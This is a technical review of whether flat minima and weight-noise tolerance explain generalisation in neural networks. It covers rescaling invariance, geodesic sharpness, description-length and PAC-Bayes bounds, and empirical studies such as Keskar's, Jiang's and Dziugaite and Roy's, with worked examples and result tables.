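Liang, Poggio, Rakhlin and Stokes proposed the Fisher–Rao norm in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). Its square is

wᵀFw

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of ggᵀ over examples, and g is the gradient of the loss on one example with a label drawn from the network's own predictions. The expression is therefore the average of (gᵀw)², and gᵀw is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage.

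In a ReLU network with K layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴷ. The rate at which the output changes under this scaling depends only on the outputs, so the norm is the same for all weights that compute the same function. However, the norm measures sensitivity only to this scaling, which is a single direction in weight space. For regression with squared error, wᵀFw on the training inputs is K² times the mean squared output (4 in the two-weight example). All networks that fit the training data perfectly therefore get the same value, including any that do badly on test data. In classifiers, the value can vary between such networks, but only with their output scores on the training examples.

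Tsuzuku and colleagues show that a simpler version, which uses only the diagonal of F, Σwᵢ²E[gᵢ²], lacks this invariance. For example, the weights (½, ½) and (1, 0) make the output w₁x + w₂x the same function. The full matrix gives both the same value, but the diagonal version is twice as large for (1, 0).

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define a measure for one chosen layer. If w_s is the row of weights leading into neuron s, and H_{s,t} is the table of second derivatives between the weights in rows s and t, relative flatness is

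κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_{s,t}), summed over all pairs s, t

where ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. In the two-weight example, κ for the first layer is w₁²w₂², which is 1 for both networks.

Linear regression shows why relative flatness includes the size of the weights. The squared error has the same Hessian everywhere, so raw sharpness is the same for every solution. Relative flatness multiplies this constant curvature by the squared length of the weights, which gives the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method for avoiding overfitting.

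Multiplying the weights by the curvature also connects weight noise to changes in the layer's inputs, or features. Changing the features from φ to φ + Aφ has the same effect on the layer's output as changing the weights from w to w + wA. *FAM* (2023), which uses relative flatness as a training penalty, explains that this measure exactly describes robustness to such feature changes at a local minimum, but only if small changes in the features don't alter the correct labels.

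Rescaling whole layers or the neurons of the chosen layer leaves κ unchanged, but rescaling a single neuron in the layer below changes it. For the last layer of the network with two hidden neurons, κ rises from 4 to 102 when the first neuron's weights change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1. κ also leaves out noise in the other layers, so a low value at one layer does not guarantee that the whole network tolerates noise.

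### Attention layers have more symmetries

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, contain attention layers. These layers compute how strongly each part of the input should influence each other part, using a query matrix G and a key matrix H. The strengths depend on G and H only through the product GHᵀ. Replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A, because A⁻¹A cancels. If A is diagonal, the replacement only rescales individual columns. When G and H have 64 columns each, a diagonal A has 64 free entries, while a general A has 64² = 4,096. The layer's value and output matrices have a similar symmetry.

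With these extra symmetries, the rescaling argument also applies to adaptive sharpness. Let G = (1, 0) and H = (1, 1), so that GHᵀ = 1, and let the loss be ½(GHᵀ − 1)². Noise at 10% of each weight's size raises the loss by 0.01 on average. One choice of A turns the matrices into (1, −10) and (11, 1). The product is still 11 − 10 = 1, but the same relative noise now raises the loss by 2.2 on average, because it changes the two large terms by different amounts and their sum moves away from 1.

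Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspect that this is why adaptive sharpness works poorly on transformers. They find that symmetries make half of the parameter dimensions redundant in a single-head attention layer whose four matrices are all square. The share is smaller with more heads, falling to 1/24 for twelve heads that divide the width equally.

Their measure, geodesic sharpness, treats all the weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point:

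1. They measure the length of a change with a rule that gives the same answer for all equivalent weights. For G and H, one such rule gives a squared length of tr((GᵀG)⁻¹δ_Gᵀδ_G) + tr((HᵀH)⁻¹δ_Hᵀδ_H), which compares each change with the matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry.
2. They remove the part of the change that only leads to other equivalent weights.
3. They follow the change along a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line under this rule, and take the largest rise in loss over all changes of length at most ρ.

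In the two-weight example, a geodesic multiplies both weights by the same factor, so neither can reach zero. With ρ = 0.1, the worst rise is 0.0115 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Adaptive sharpness, which uses straight lines, gives 0.0107. No exact formula is known for the geodesics in attention layers, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them to second order. A first-order approximation gives adaptive sharpness.

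They compared the measures on 50 small linear networks for a regression task, on 72 vision transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet from the same starting model, and on 35 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the generalisation gap, including two versions of geodesic sharpness that define length differently.

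| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Small linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Removing the symmetries gives stronger correlations than adaptive sharpness does in all three rows, but two of the correlations are negative. In those two rows, the sharper networks had the smaller gap, which is the opposite of what the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the sign varies between tasks for reasons they can't yet explain, and that this limits geodesic sharpness as a predictor. On a new task, it would not be enough on its own to choose between two networks.

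### Which rescalings training produces

A common-sense reply to Dinh and colleagues is that training does not reach arbitrary rescalings. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. Only a network that starts with very unequal weights can end at (10, 0.1).

Larger learning rates rule out the sharpest minima. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, recalls the classical condition that gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only if the learning rate times the largest curvature is at most 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature can be at most 20, so training could settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 100. Miyagawa also proves that, after the symmetries are removed, the trace of the Hessian is at most 2B/η at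 any perfect fit where stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and learning rate η is stable. Small batches and large learning rates therefore favour flat minima. The proof assumes squared error and a version of the algorithm that moves between whole sets of equivalent weights, whereas ordinary training moves the weights themselves.

The reply holds for extreme rescalings but not for moderate ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two-weight network can still settle anywhere from w₁ = 0.22 to w₁ = 4.5, a range over which the trace varies tenfold. The weight-decay result of Kwon and colleagues suggests that ordinary training settings also shift the scale of the weights in real networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that in larger models with normalisation layers, raw sharpness could no longer separate networks trained on random labels from the rest, although nobody had deliberately rescaled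 the networks. Raw sharpness is therefore most reliable for comparing networks of the same design with similar training, and least reliable when the settings being compared affect the size of the weights.

### Fragile weights and fragile functions

It helps to separate two questions: how fragile is this set of weights, and how fragile is this function?

If an engineer rounds every weight to the nearest quarter to save memory, the pair (1, 1) is unchanged, but (10, 0.1) becomes (10, 0) and the output drops from 1 to 0. Raw sharpness captures this difference between the two networks, and a measure that gave them the same score would miss it. The right measure depends on the type of noise. Rounding to a fixed grid causes errors of similar size in all weights, as raw sharpness assumes, while floating-point rounding causes errors roughly proportional to each weight's size, as adaptive sharpness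 assumes.

Test error, however, depends only on the function a network computes. A measure of noise tolerance that explains test error should therefore have the same value for all weights that compute the same function. Invariance to rescaling meets only part of this requirement. For example, the output w₁x + w₂x with x = 1 is the same for the weights (½, ½) and (1, 0). Noise at 10% of each weight's size raises a loss of half the squared error by 0.0025 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second, because independent errors in two small weights partly cancel. Adaptive sharpness therefore still depends on how the computation is divided among neurons. A function's fragility could instead be defined as the lowest sharpness among all the weights that compute it, which is a trace of 2 in the two-weight example, but nobody can search all equivalent weights of a large network.

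The rescaling argument rules out any theory in which raw sharpness alone determines test error. A theory that explains test error by sharpness must also account for something else, such as the size of the weights or how training produced them. Raw sharpness could still predict test error among networks that training actually produces, since similar training may give their weights similar scales.

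## Theoretical arguments that noise tolerance limits test error

Even if sharpness predicts test error among networks that training produces, this does not explain why damage from noise in the weights should be related to mistakes on new data. Researchers have given three main reasons. Weights that tolerate noise can be written with fewer digits, new data may shift the loss surface slightly, and a theorem called the PAC-Bayes bound limits the test error of a network with noisy weights.

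### Weights that need fewer digits

The argument about digits goes back to Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). In their setup, a sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits a correction for each example where the output is off. Memorising the outputs doesn't shorten the message, because the information moves from the corrections into the weights. By the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the shortest total message, and Hinton and van Camp expect it to generalise well.

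Noise tolerance shortens the message because a weight that can vary harmlessly need not be sent precisely. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a Gaussian distribution P for the weight, called the prior. Training produces another Gaussian, Q, centred on the trained value and as wide as the noise the weight tolerates. The transmission then works as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value from Q.
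2. The sender transmits this value in a code based on P. This is expensive, because the value has many digits.
3. The receiver uses the weights and corrections to reconstruct the right outputs, repeats the training, and so obtains Q too.
4. From Q and the value drawn from it, the receiver works out the random bits. Since those bits have arrived as well, they count as a refund.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained weight is 0.5. If the weight tolerates noise with σ = 0.1 and the sender specifies it to the nearest 0.0001, the transmission costs 14.8 bits on average and the refund is 12.0, which leaves 2.8 bits. A weight that tolerates only σ = 0.01 costs 6.1 bits. The number of decimal places cancels out, and the net cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Q and P, a measure of how much they differ:

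KL(Q‖P) = ln(σ_P/σ_Q) + [σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_Q − μ_P)²] / (2σ_P²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distribution, and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. The number of bits depends on both the tolerated noise σ_Q and the trained weight's distance from the centre of the prior.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the idea into a training method in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a forerunner of their longer *Flat Minima* (1997). The method looks for a large box around the weights within which the training error stays tolerable, since a box with longer sides means that fewer digits are needed to specify the weights. One of their tests used 200 noisy training points, some with wrong labels, for which no classifier can have an error below 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above this limit, and ten networks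 trained for flatness ended at most 0.25 points above it. However, only one hidden neuron still contributed to the output in the flat networks, so the test cannot separate the benefit of flatness from that of a smaller network.

Description length also differs from sharpness. The earlier networks A and B have 50 weights each. A has curvature 100 along one weight, 1 along another and none along the rest, while B has curvature 10 along all of them. Suppose that every weight lies at the centre of a prior with standard deviation 1, and that the noise may raise the loss by 0.1 on average. A's 48 flat weights add nothing to the description length, because their noise can be as wide as the prior. If the other two each account for half of the permitted rise in loss, they need about 5 bits together. B's weights need about 246 bits. Yet A looks worse by worst-case sharpness, because it has the larger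 top eigenvalue. Description length depends mainly on how many weights need precise values, so a few very sensitive weights add little to it.

### Do short descriptions generalise?

There is a theorem behind this step. If a code fixed before training describes a network in b bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

test error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

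With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 for a description of about 1,700 bits and reaches 1, where the guarantee becomes empty, at about 173,000 bits. To stay below that limit, a network with a million weights must be described in less than 0.17 bits per weight. A weight that tolerates ten times as much noise needs about 3.3 fewer bits, but reducing the average from 7.3 bits per weight to 4 still leaves a penalty of nearly 5. Most of the weights would have to tolerate so much noise that they need almost no bits.

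*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) obtains useful guarantees of this type by first training a network on part of the data and then describing only a small adjustment to it. On CIFAR-10, the adjustment took about 30 bytes to describe. The resulting network had a test error of 14.95%, with a guaranteed upper bound of 20.15%. But the adjustment improved the network only marginally, if at all, so this description leaves out most of what the network had learned.

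Some evidence suggests that whole networks have fairly short descriptions. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data, even when the bits needed to describe the weights were counted. A good guarantee on test error would require a still shorter description. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, cautions that choosing simple models in this way doesn't automatically help without further assumptions about the data and the architecture.

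### If test data shift the loss surface

A little algebra makes the picture of a shifted valley exact. Suppose the test loss is a copy of the training loss, displaced by a vector s in weight space. At a minimum of the training loss, the test loss is then higher by about ½sᵀHs. If the shift in each weight is random with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average rise is

(τ²/2) · tr(H)

This is the average-case sharpness for noise with σ = τ. Under these assumptions, adding noise to the weights would simulate the effect of new data, and the generalisation gap would equal the damage from noise.

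The argument depends on the training and test minima being as far apart in flat valleys as in sharp ones. This assumption can fail even in simple regression. Let the output be y = wx plus noise with variance 1, let the loss be half the squared error, and fit w to 100 examples. If every input is x = 1, the curvature is 1 and the fitted weight typically differs from the true one by 0.1, so the test loss is on average 0.005 above its minimum. If every input is x = 10, the curvature is 100 but the fitted weight typically differs by only 0.01, so the average excess loss is again 0.005. Higher curvature makes the loss more sensitive to errors in the weight, but it also makes those errors smaller, and here the two effects cancel exactly.

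More generally, replacing the training data with test data may tilt the loss surface at the training minimum. If the tilt has gradient g and the curvature H stays the same, the minimum moves by −H⁻¹g and the excess loss is ½gᵀH⁻¹g. For a given tilt, this loss is larger in a flat valley. In the regression example, the typical tilt is ten times as large for x = 10 as for x = 1, which cancels the effect of the higher curvature.

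Equal shifts are also incompatible with rescaling. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the settings (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) compute the same function and so must have the same test loss, but equal random shifts would raise the loss far more at (10, 0.1). The shift therefore has to depend on which weights represent the function.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed similar assumptions to link flatness to low overfitting. They assumed that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that training would favour if it had the full, noisy relation between inputs and outputs instead of a finite sample. They also assumed that the regions with low error on this relation are not too narrow. These assumptions are plausible when the training data are informative, but they are about the problem being learned, so measuring the flatness of the training loss cannot confirm them.

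### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds require no assumption about how the loss surface moves. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". One standard version, which Bazinet and colleagues also use, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

E_Q[test error] ≤ E_Q[training error] + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the test data.
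- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights that does not depend on those examples.
- Q, called the posterior, is a distribution over weights that may depend on them, such as the trained weights plus Gaussian noise.
- E_Q is the average over networks drawn from Q.
- KL(Q‖P) is the same divergence as in the description-length argument, now for all the weights together.
- δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, for example 0.05.

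The proof has three main steps:

1. For any single network chosen before anyone sees the data, the training error is a fair estimate of the test error. The chance of a large discrepancy falls exponentially with n.
2. The same is true on average over networks drawn from P. With high probability, networks with misleadingly low training errors therefore make up only a tiny share of P.
3. Training can choose a Q that favours exactly those networks. But for any quantity f that depends on the network, E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[eᶠ]. A Q that concentrates on networks that are rare under P must therefore have a large KL divergence.

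Widening Q usually brings it closer to P but also raises the noisy training error. If a network tolerates noise, Q can be wide without raising this error much.

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, and the trained weights are at distance d = 10 from their initial values. Centre P on those initial values and Q on the trained weights, with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation σ in every weight for both. The variance terms in the KL formula then cancel, which leaves

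KL(Q‖P) = d² / (2σ²)

| Noise σ | KL divergence | Penalty for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 2.04 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.10 |

The penalty is roughly d/(2σ√n), so doubling the tolerated noise has the same effect as halving the distance or using four times as many examples. If the noisy training error is 2% at both σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the test error is guaranteed to be at most 43% with the smaller noise and 22% with the larger. At σ = 0.01, the bound is above 100%, so it is uninformative. The number of weights doesn't appear in the penalty, unlike in many classical bounds.

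### Dziugaite and Roy's bounds for MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) showed that such a bound can give useful numbers for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After ordinary training had brought the training error to 0.2% or less, they searched for a good Q.

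They centred the prior on the random initial weights and gave it the same variance in every direction. Each weight in Q had its own noise variance, which started at the weight's absolute value. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights, their noise variances and the prior's variance for 200,000 steps to lower the noisy training loss plus the penalty. Because the prior's variance must not depend on the data, they restricted it to a list of values fixed in advance and added a small extra penalty for choosing from the list. At the prior variance's starting value, this extra penalty adds about 12 to a KL divergence of over 5,000. They estimated the noisy training error for the final bound from 150,000 draws.

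| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, original | Test error, noisy | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |

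The bounds are about five to six times the noisy networks' actual test errors, but well below the 50% expected from guessing. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the theorem that is tighter when the training error is low. For the first network, the square-root version would give about 24.5% instead of 16.1%.

They also trained a network with one layer of 600 hidden neurons on random labels. Its KL divergence was 201,131, its noisy training error was 11.2%, and its bound was above 100%. The method found a wide region of good weights near the networks trained on real labels, but found none wide enough to give a bound below 100% near the network trained on random labels. With real labels, the original weights remained well inside the region covered by the final noise, so the search had not moved to an unrelated solution.

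### From the noisy network back to the original

The bound covers networks with noise in their weights, whereas people normally use the network without noise. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the noise-free networks made about half as many errors as the noisy ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. It limits the average error of the noisy networks, and the noise-free network could have a high error even when that average is low. The bound does apply if the network is deployed with the same noise.

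Bazinet and colleagues offer another way around it. If two networks give different answers on 3% of images, their test errors can differ by at most three percentage points. A guarantee for one network and an estimate of how often the two disagree therefore give a guarantee for the other. Estimating the disagreement requires only unlabelled images. The team trained noisy networks with guaranteed test errors of at most 2.28% on MNIST and 14.04% on CIFAR-10. From these they obtained guarantees of 4.83% and 28.13% for ordinary networks, whose measured test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%.

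This solves the formal problem but loosens the bound. The noisy networks were trained separately, not made by adding noise to the ordinary networks. The guarantee for an ordinary network therefore depends on the noise tolerance of another network that makes similar predictions, so an ordinary network could be very fragile and still have a good guarantee.

### How much of the work the prior does

The penalty depends on the distance between the weights and the prior's centre as well as on the noise. A network that tolerates twice as much noise as another but lies twice as far from the centre has the same penalty, so the choice of centre can matter more than differences in tolerance. In Dziugaite and Roy's smallest one-layer network, the random initial weights have a length of about 24. Centring the prior on zero instead of on these weights would bring the penalty to about 1 at σ = 0.05, even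 if training had hardly moved them.

The prior can also come from training, provided that the bound is computed on different examples. Bazinet and colleagues trained their networks on 20% of the MNIST training images, and on 60% to 70% of those in CIFAR-10, before adding noise. The KL divergences were 4.68 and 1.62, compared with more than 5,000 for Dziugaite and Roy. The CIFAR-10 guarantee of 14.04% is close to the noisy network's test error of 11.33%.

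These bounds are valid and much tighter, but they explain less. With a KL divergence of 1.62, Q is almost the same as P, so calculating the bound is much like testing a finished network on unseen images. Most of the learning happened earlier, on the first part of the data, and the bound doesn't explain why that learning generalised. Dziugaite and Roy's looser bounds start from random weights, so they have to account for everything the network learned.

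### Rescaling changes the bound

The KL divergence compares distributions over weights, so it also changes under rescaling. For example, if the weights are (1, 1) with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the prior is centred on zero with the same noise, the KL divergence is 100. Multiplying the first weight and its noise by ten, and dividing the second weight and its noise by ten, does not change the distribution over functions, so the noisy training and test errors stay the same. But the KL divergence from the same prior rises to about 5,050.

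The theorem still holds, since both bounds are valid and one can use the lower. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, developed an algorithm that finds the rescaling with the smallest KL divergence for ReLU networks and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. They tested it on fully connected networks for MNIST and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million weights. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative. They also prove that comparing distributions over functions, or over a representation that merges all rescaled copies of a network, can never give a larger divergence than comparing distributions over weights, but these divergences are usually too hard to compute.

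### Tighter bounds that do without weight noise

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds on the test error of neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data. On MNIST the difference can be small. Göring and colleagues list a 2021 PAC-Bayes bound of about 2.3% for a noisy network with a test error of about 1.4%. The gap is larger on harder image datasets, and the tightest recent bounds for ordinary networks don't rely on the noise tolerance of their weights.

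The best guarantee that Bazinet and colleagues obtained for their CIFAR-10 network, 17.36%, came from a second network trained on a random subset of the data and evaluated on the rest. Göring and colleagues replace the second network with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the features in the last hidden layer. They divide the training data into five parts and train five more networks, each without one of the parts. Their bound adds three rates, each with an allowance for chance:

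1. how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the part left out
2. how often it disagrees with the network whose features it uses
3. how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, measured on unlabelled images

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gives a guarantee of 13.0%, while the test error is 4.7%. For a ResNet-50, the guarantee is 12.4% and the test error is 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 has a guarantee of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%. The calculation uses no prior over the weights and no measure of their size.

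Göring and colleagues suspect that bounds based on weight noise are often loose because of the final readout, the layer that turns features into labels. A PAC-Bayes bound for the whole network has to limit the noise to what the readout can withstand, even if the features could withstand more. In the experiment described at the start, weight noise harmed the full network more than the nearest-neighbour classifier. When Göring and colleagues repeated the experiment at σ = 0.01 with other activation functions and with some training labels replaced by wrong ones, the nearest-neighbour classifier was always more accurate under noise than the full network, by 2 to 46 percentage points.

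The comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights of its own for the noise to damage. It can also compare noisy features with other noisy features, while the readout applies a rule learned from clean ones. The experiment used training images, so it shows that noise preserves much of their grouping by class, which may not hold to the same degree for new images. Göring and colleagues say the experiment doesn't rule out tight PAC-Bayes bounds.

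### A valid bound can rank networks wrongly

The network with the smaller bound on test error can be the worse choice. For example, bounds of 20% and 30% would both hold for two networks with test errors of 5% and 2%, respectively. In Dziugaite and Roy's table, the network with the smallest bound is one of the two with the highest original test error, and the network with the lowest test error has the second-largest bound. In ten of the 13 pairs of networks whose original test errors differ, the network with the larger bound has the lower test error. These test errors differ by at most half a percentage point, so a few of the pairs might change order on another test set, but the bounds clearly do not identify the best network.

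The mismatch comes mainly from the KL divergence, which tends to grow with the size of the network while the noisy training error hardly changes. The ranking might be better among networks of the same design trained with different settings. Other bounds have the same problem, and Bazinet and colleagues mention that bounds based on the size of the weights sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation.

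The theorem also gives only an upper bound on test error. It guarantees a low average test error within a wide region of good weights near the prior. It gives no such guarantee for a narrow region, but it doesn't imply that test error there is high, so it is compatible with sharp minima that generalise well. Only experiments can show whether the more tolerant of two trained networks usually makes fewer errors.

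## Evidence that better image classifiers tolerate more weight noise

In most experiments on this question, researchers train image classifiers that all fit their training data, measure how well each one tolerates changes to its weights, and check whether the more tolerant ones do better on test images. The studies differ mainly in what they vary between the networks, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

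### Small and large batches

In 2016, Keskar and colleagues revived interest in flat minima by comparing batch sizes. They trained each of six networks from five random starting points, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training data, until the loss stopped improving. They then searched for the change that raised the loss most while moving each weight w by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1). They defined sharpness as this rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100.

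| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
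| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

If the original loss is close to zero, a sharpness of 925 means the loss rose by about 9. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so changing each weight by roughly a thousandth was enough to make the deep large-batch CIFAR-10 network far worse than guessing. The same search raised the loss of its small-batch counterpart by only about 0.09. The large-batch networks were also 12 to 84 times as sharp as the small-batch ones when the search could move the weights only within a random 100-dimensional subspace.

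In all six cases, the sharper network had lower test accuracy, but the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. On MNIST, the large batch made the network about 170 times as sharp and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while it made the shallow CIFAR-100 network 9 times as sharp and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with altered copies of the images and with adversarial training. These methods recovered some of the lost accuracy but still led to relatively sharp minima, so sharpness is unlikely to have been the only cause of the loss.

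Batch size also changes the number of weight updates. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes ten updates with batches of 5,000 and 196 with batches of 256. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) studied how to close the accuracy gap between large and small batches. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work traced the gap to the smaller number of updates and removed it completely by adjusting that number. Networks trained with large batches therefore don't have to generalise worse. The link between sharpness and test error could still hold, because the additional updates might also lead to flatter minima.

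### Thousands of networks

Varying only batch size can't show whether sharpness itself predicts generalisation or merely reflects the batch size. Jiang and colleagues therefore varied seven settings at once: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Three values for each setting gave 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. They compared about 40 measures, including those based on the largest perturbation that keeps training error at or below 10%.

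They trained every network until its loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not help to predict the generalisation gap. They left out data augmentation because it would have prevented many networks from reaching that loss. Before measuring sharpness, they merged the batch-normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights, because rescaling could otherwise have distorted the results.

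To score a measure, they compared networks that differed in only one setting. For example, 729 groups of three networks differed only in dropout rate. They computed the rank correlation between the measure and the generalisation gap within each group, averaged it over the groups for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. This procedure gives low scores to measures that track only one setting. A measure that tracked only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.36 over all the networks together, but would score only 0.11 under this procedure.

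Worst-case sharpness with perturbations scaled to the size of each weight was the best of the measures. The version with random noise performed worse.

| Setting varied | Worst-case sharpness, scaled | Average-case sharpness, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.505 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.147 |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.186 |
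| Width | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.215 |
| Average of the seven | 0.516 | 0.315 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.516 means the measure puts about 76% of pairs in the right order. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true generalisation gaps. Ranking the networks by these noisy gaps gave a score of 0.487, slightly below that of worst-case sharpness. The number of weights scored −0.154, and a bound based on the size of each layer's largest singular value scored −0.434, so networks with lower values of these two measures tended to have larger gaps.

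This is the strongest support for the link among the older studies, but the evidence is better for deliberate perturbations than for the random noise of the basic experiment. The random-noise measure ranked two networks with different dropout rates incorrectly more often than correctly. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether each measure still carried information about the generalisation gap once up to two of the settings were known. Scaled worst-case sharpness again scored highest, but only 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues describe their controls as a small step towards finding causes, and note that their networks were small compared with those in practical use.

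### Noise resilience in a competition

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition to predict test error from a trained network and its training data. Entrants submitted a formula without seeing the networks used for the final ranking. The score measured how much information the formula gave about generalisation error beyond what the training settings already gave. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020) describes the entry that came fifth.

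The measure adds Gaussian noise to a layer's inputs, in proportion to their size, and records the relative change in the layer's output. It averages the logarithm of this change over layers and training images. The weights stay fixed and each image gets its own noise, whereas a change to the weights affects all images together. The result is therefore evidence about a type of noise related to weight noise.

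The measure scored 7.76, 8.02, 0.67 and 9.58 on the four final tasks. Its average of 6.51 hides the failure on one task, but was well above the 4.01 of the next best measure that Morwani and colleagues tried there. On the practice tasks, some of their other measures did much better, and they concluded that none of their measures worked best on every task.

### Averages and worst cases

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) proposed judging each measure by its worst case, rather than by its average as Jiang and colleagues had done. A measure could correctly predict the effect of nine ordinary changes to the training settings and always get a tenth backwards. It would be right 90% of the time on average, but as an explanation of generalisation it must be missing something.

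Their test works as follows:

1. Choose two training set-ups that differ in one respect, such as a depth of three layers or four.
2. Train ten networks with each set-up, using different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs.
3. Ignore pairs whose generalisation errors are too close to tell apart with the available test images, and give more weight to pairs with a larger difference.
4. Record how often the measure picks the wrong network as the one with the larger error.
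5. Repeat this for all pairs of set-ups, and report the highest error rate as well as the average.

The test covered 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and the house-number images, with over 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of set-ups, so by this standard none did better than chance.

In the more detailed results, random-noise measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did comparatively well. They had low error rates on average, and some correctly predicted the effects of many changes in depth, which most other measures failed to do. One such measure, which scales the noise to the size of the weights, reliably predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth occurred on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. Measures based on the size of the weights did better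 for changes in learning rate. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set.

Changes in width were hard to judge because only 328 of the 4,000 pairs of set-ups that differed in width had differences in test error large enough to measure. Small average correlations for width in other studies may therefore partly reflect chance.

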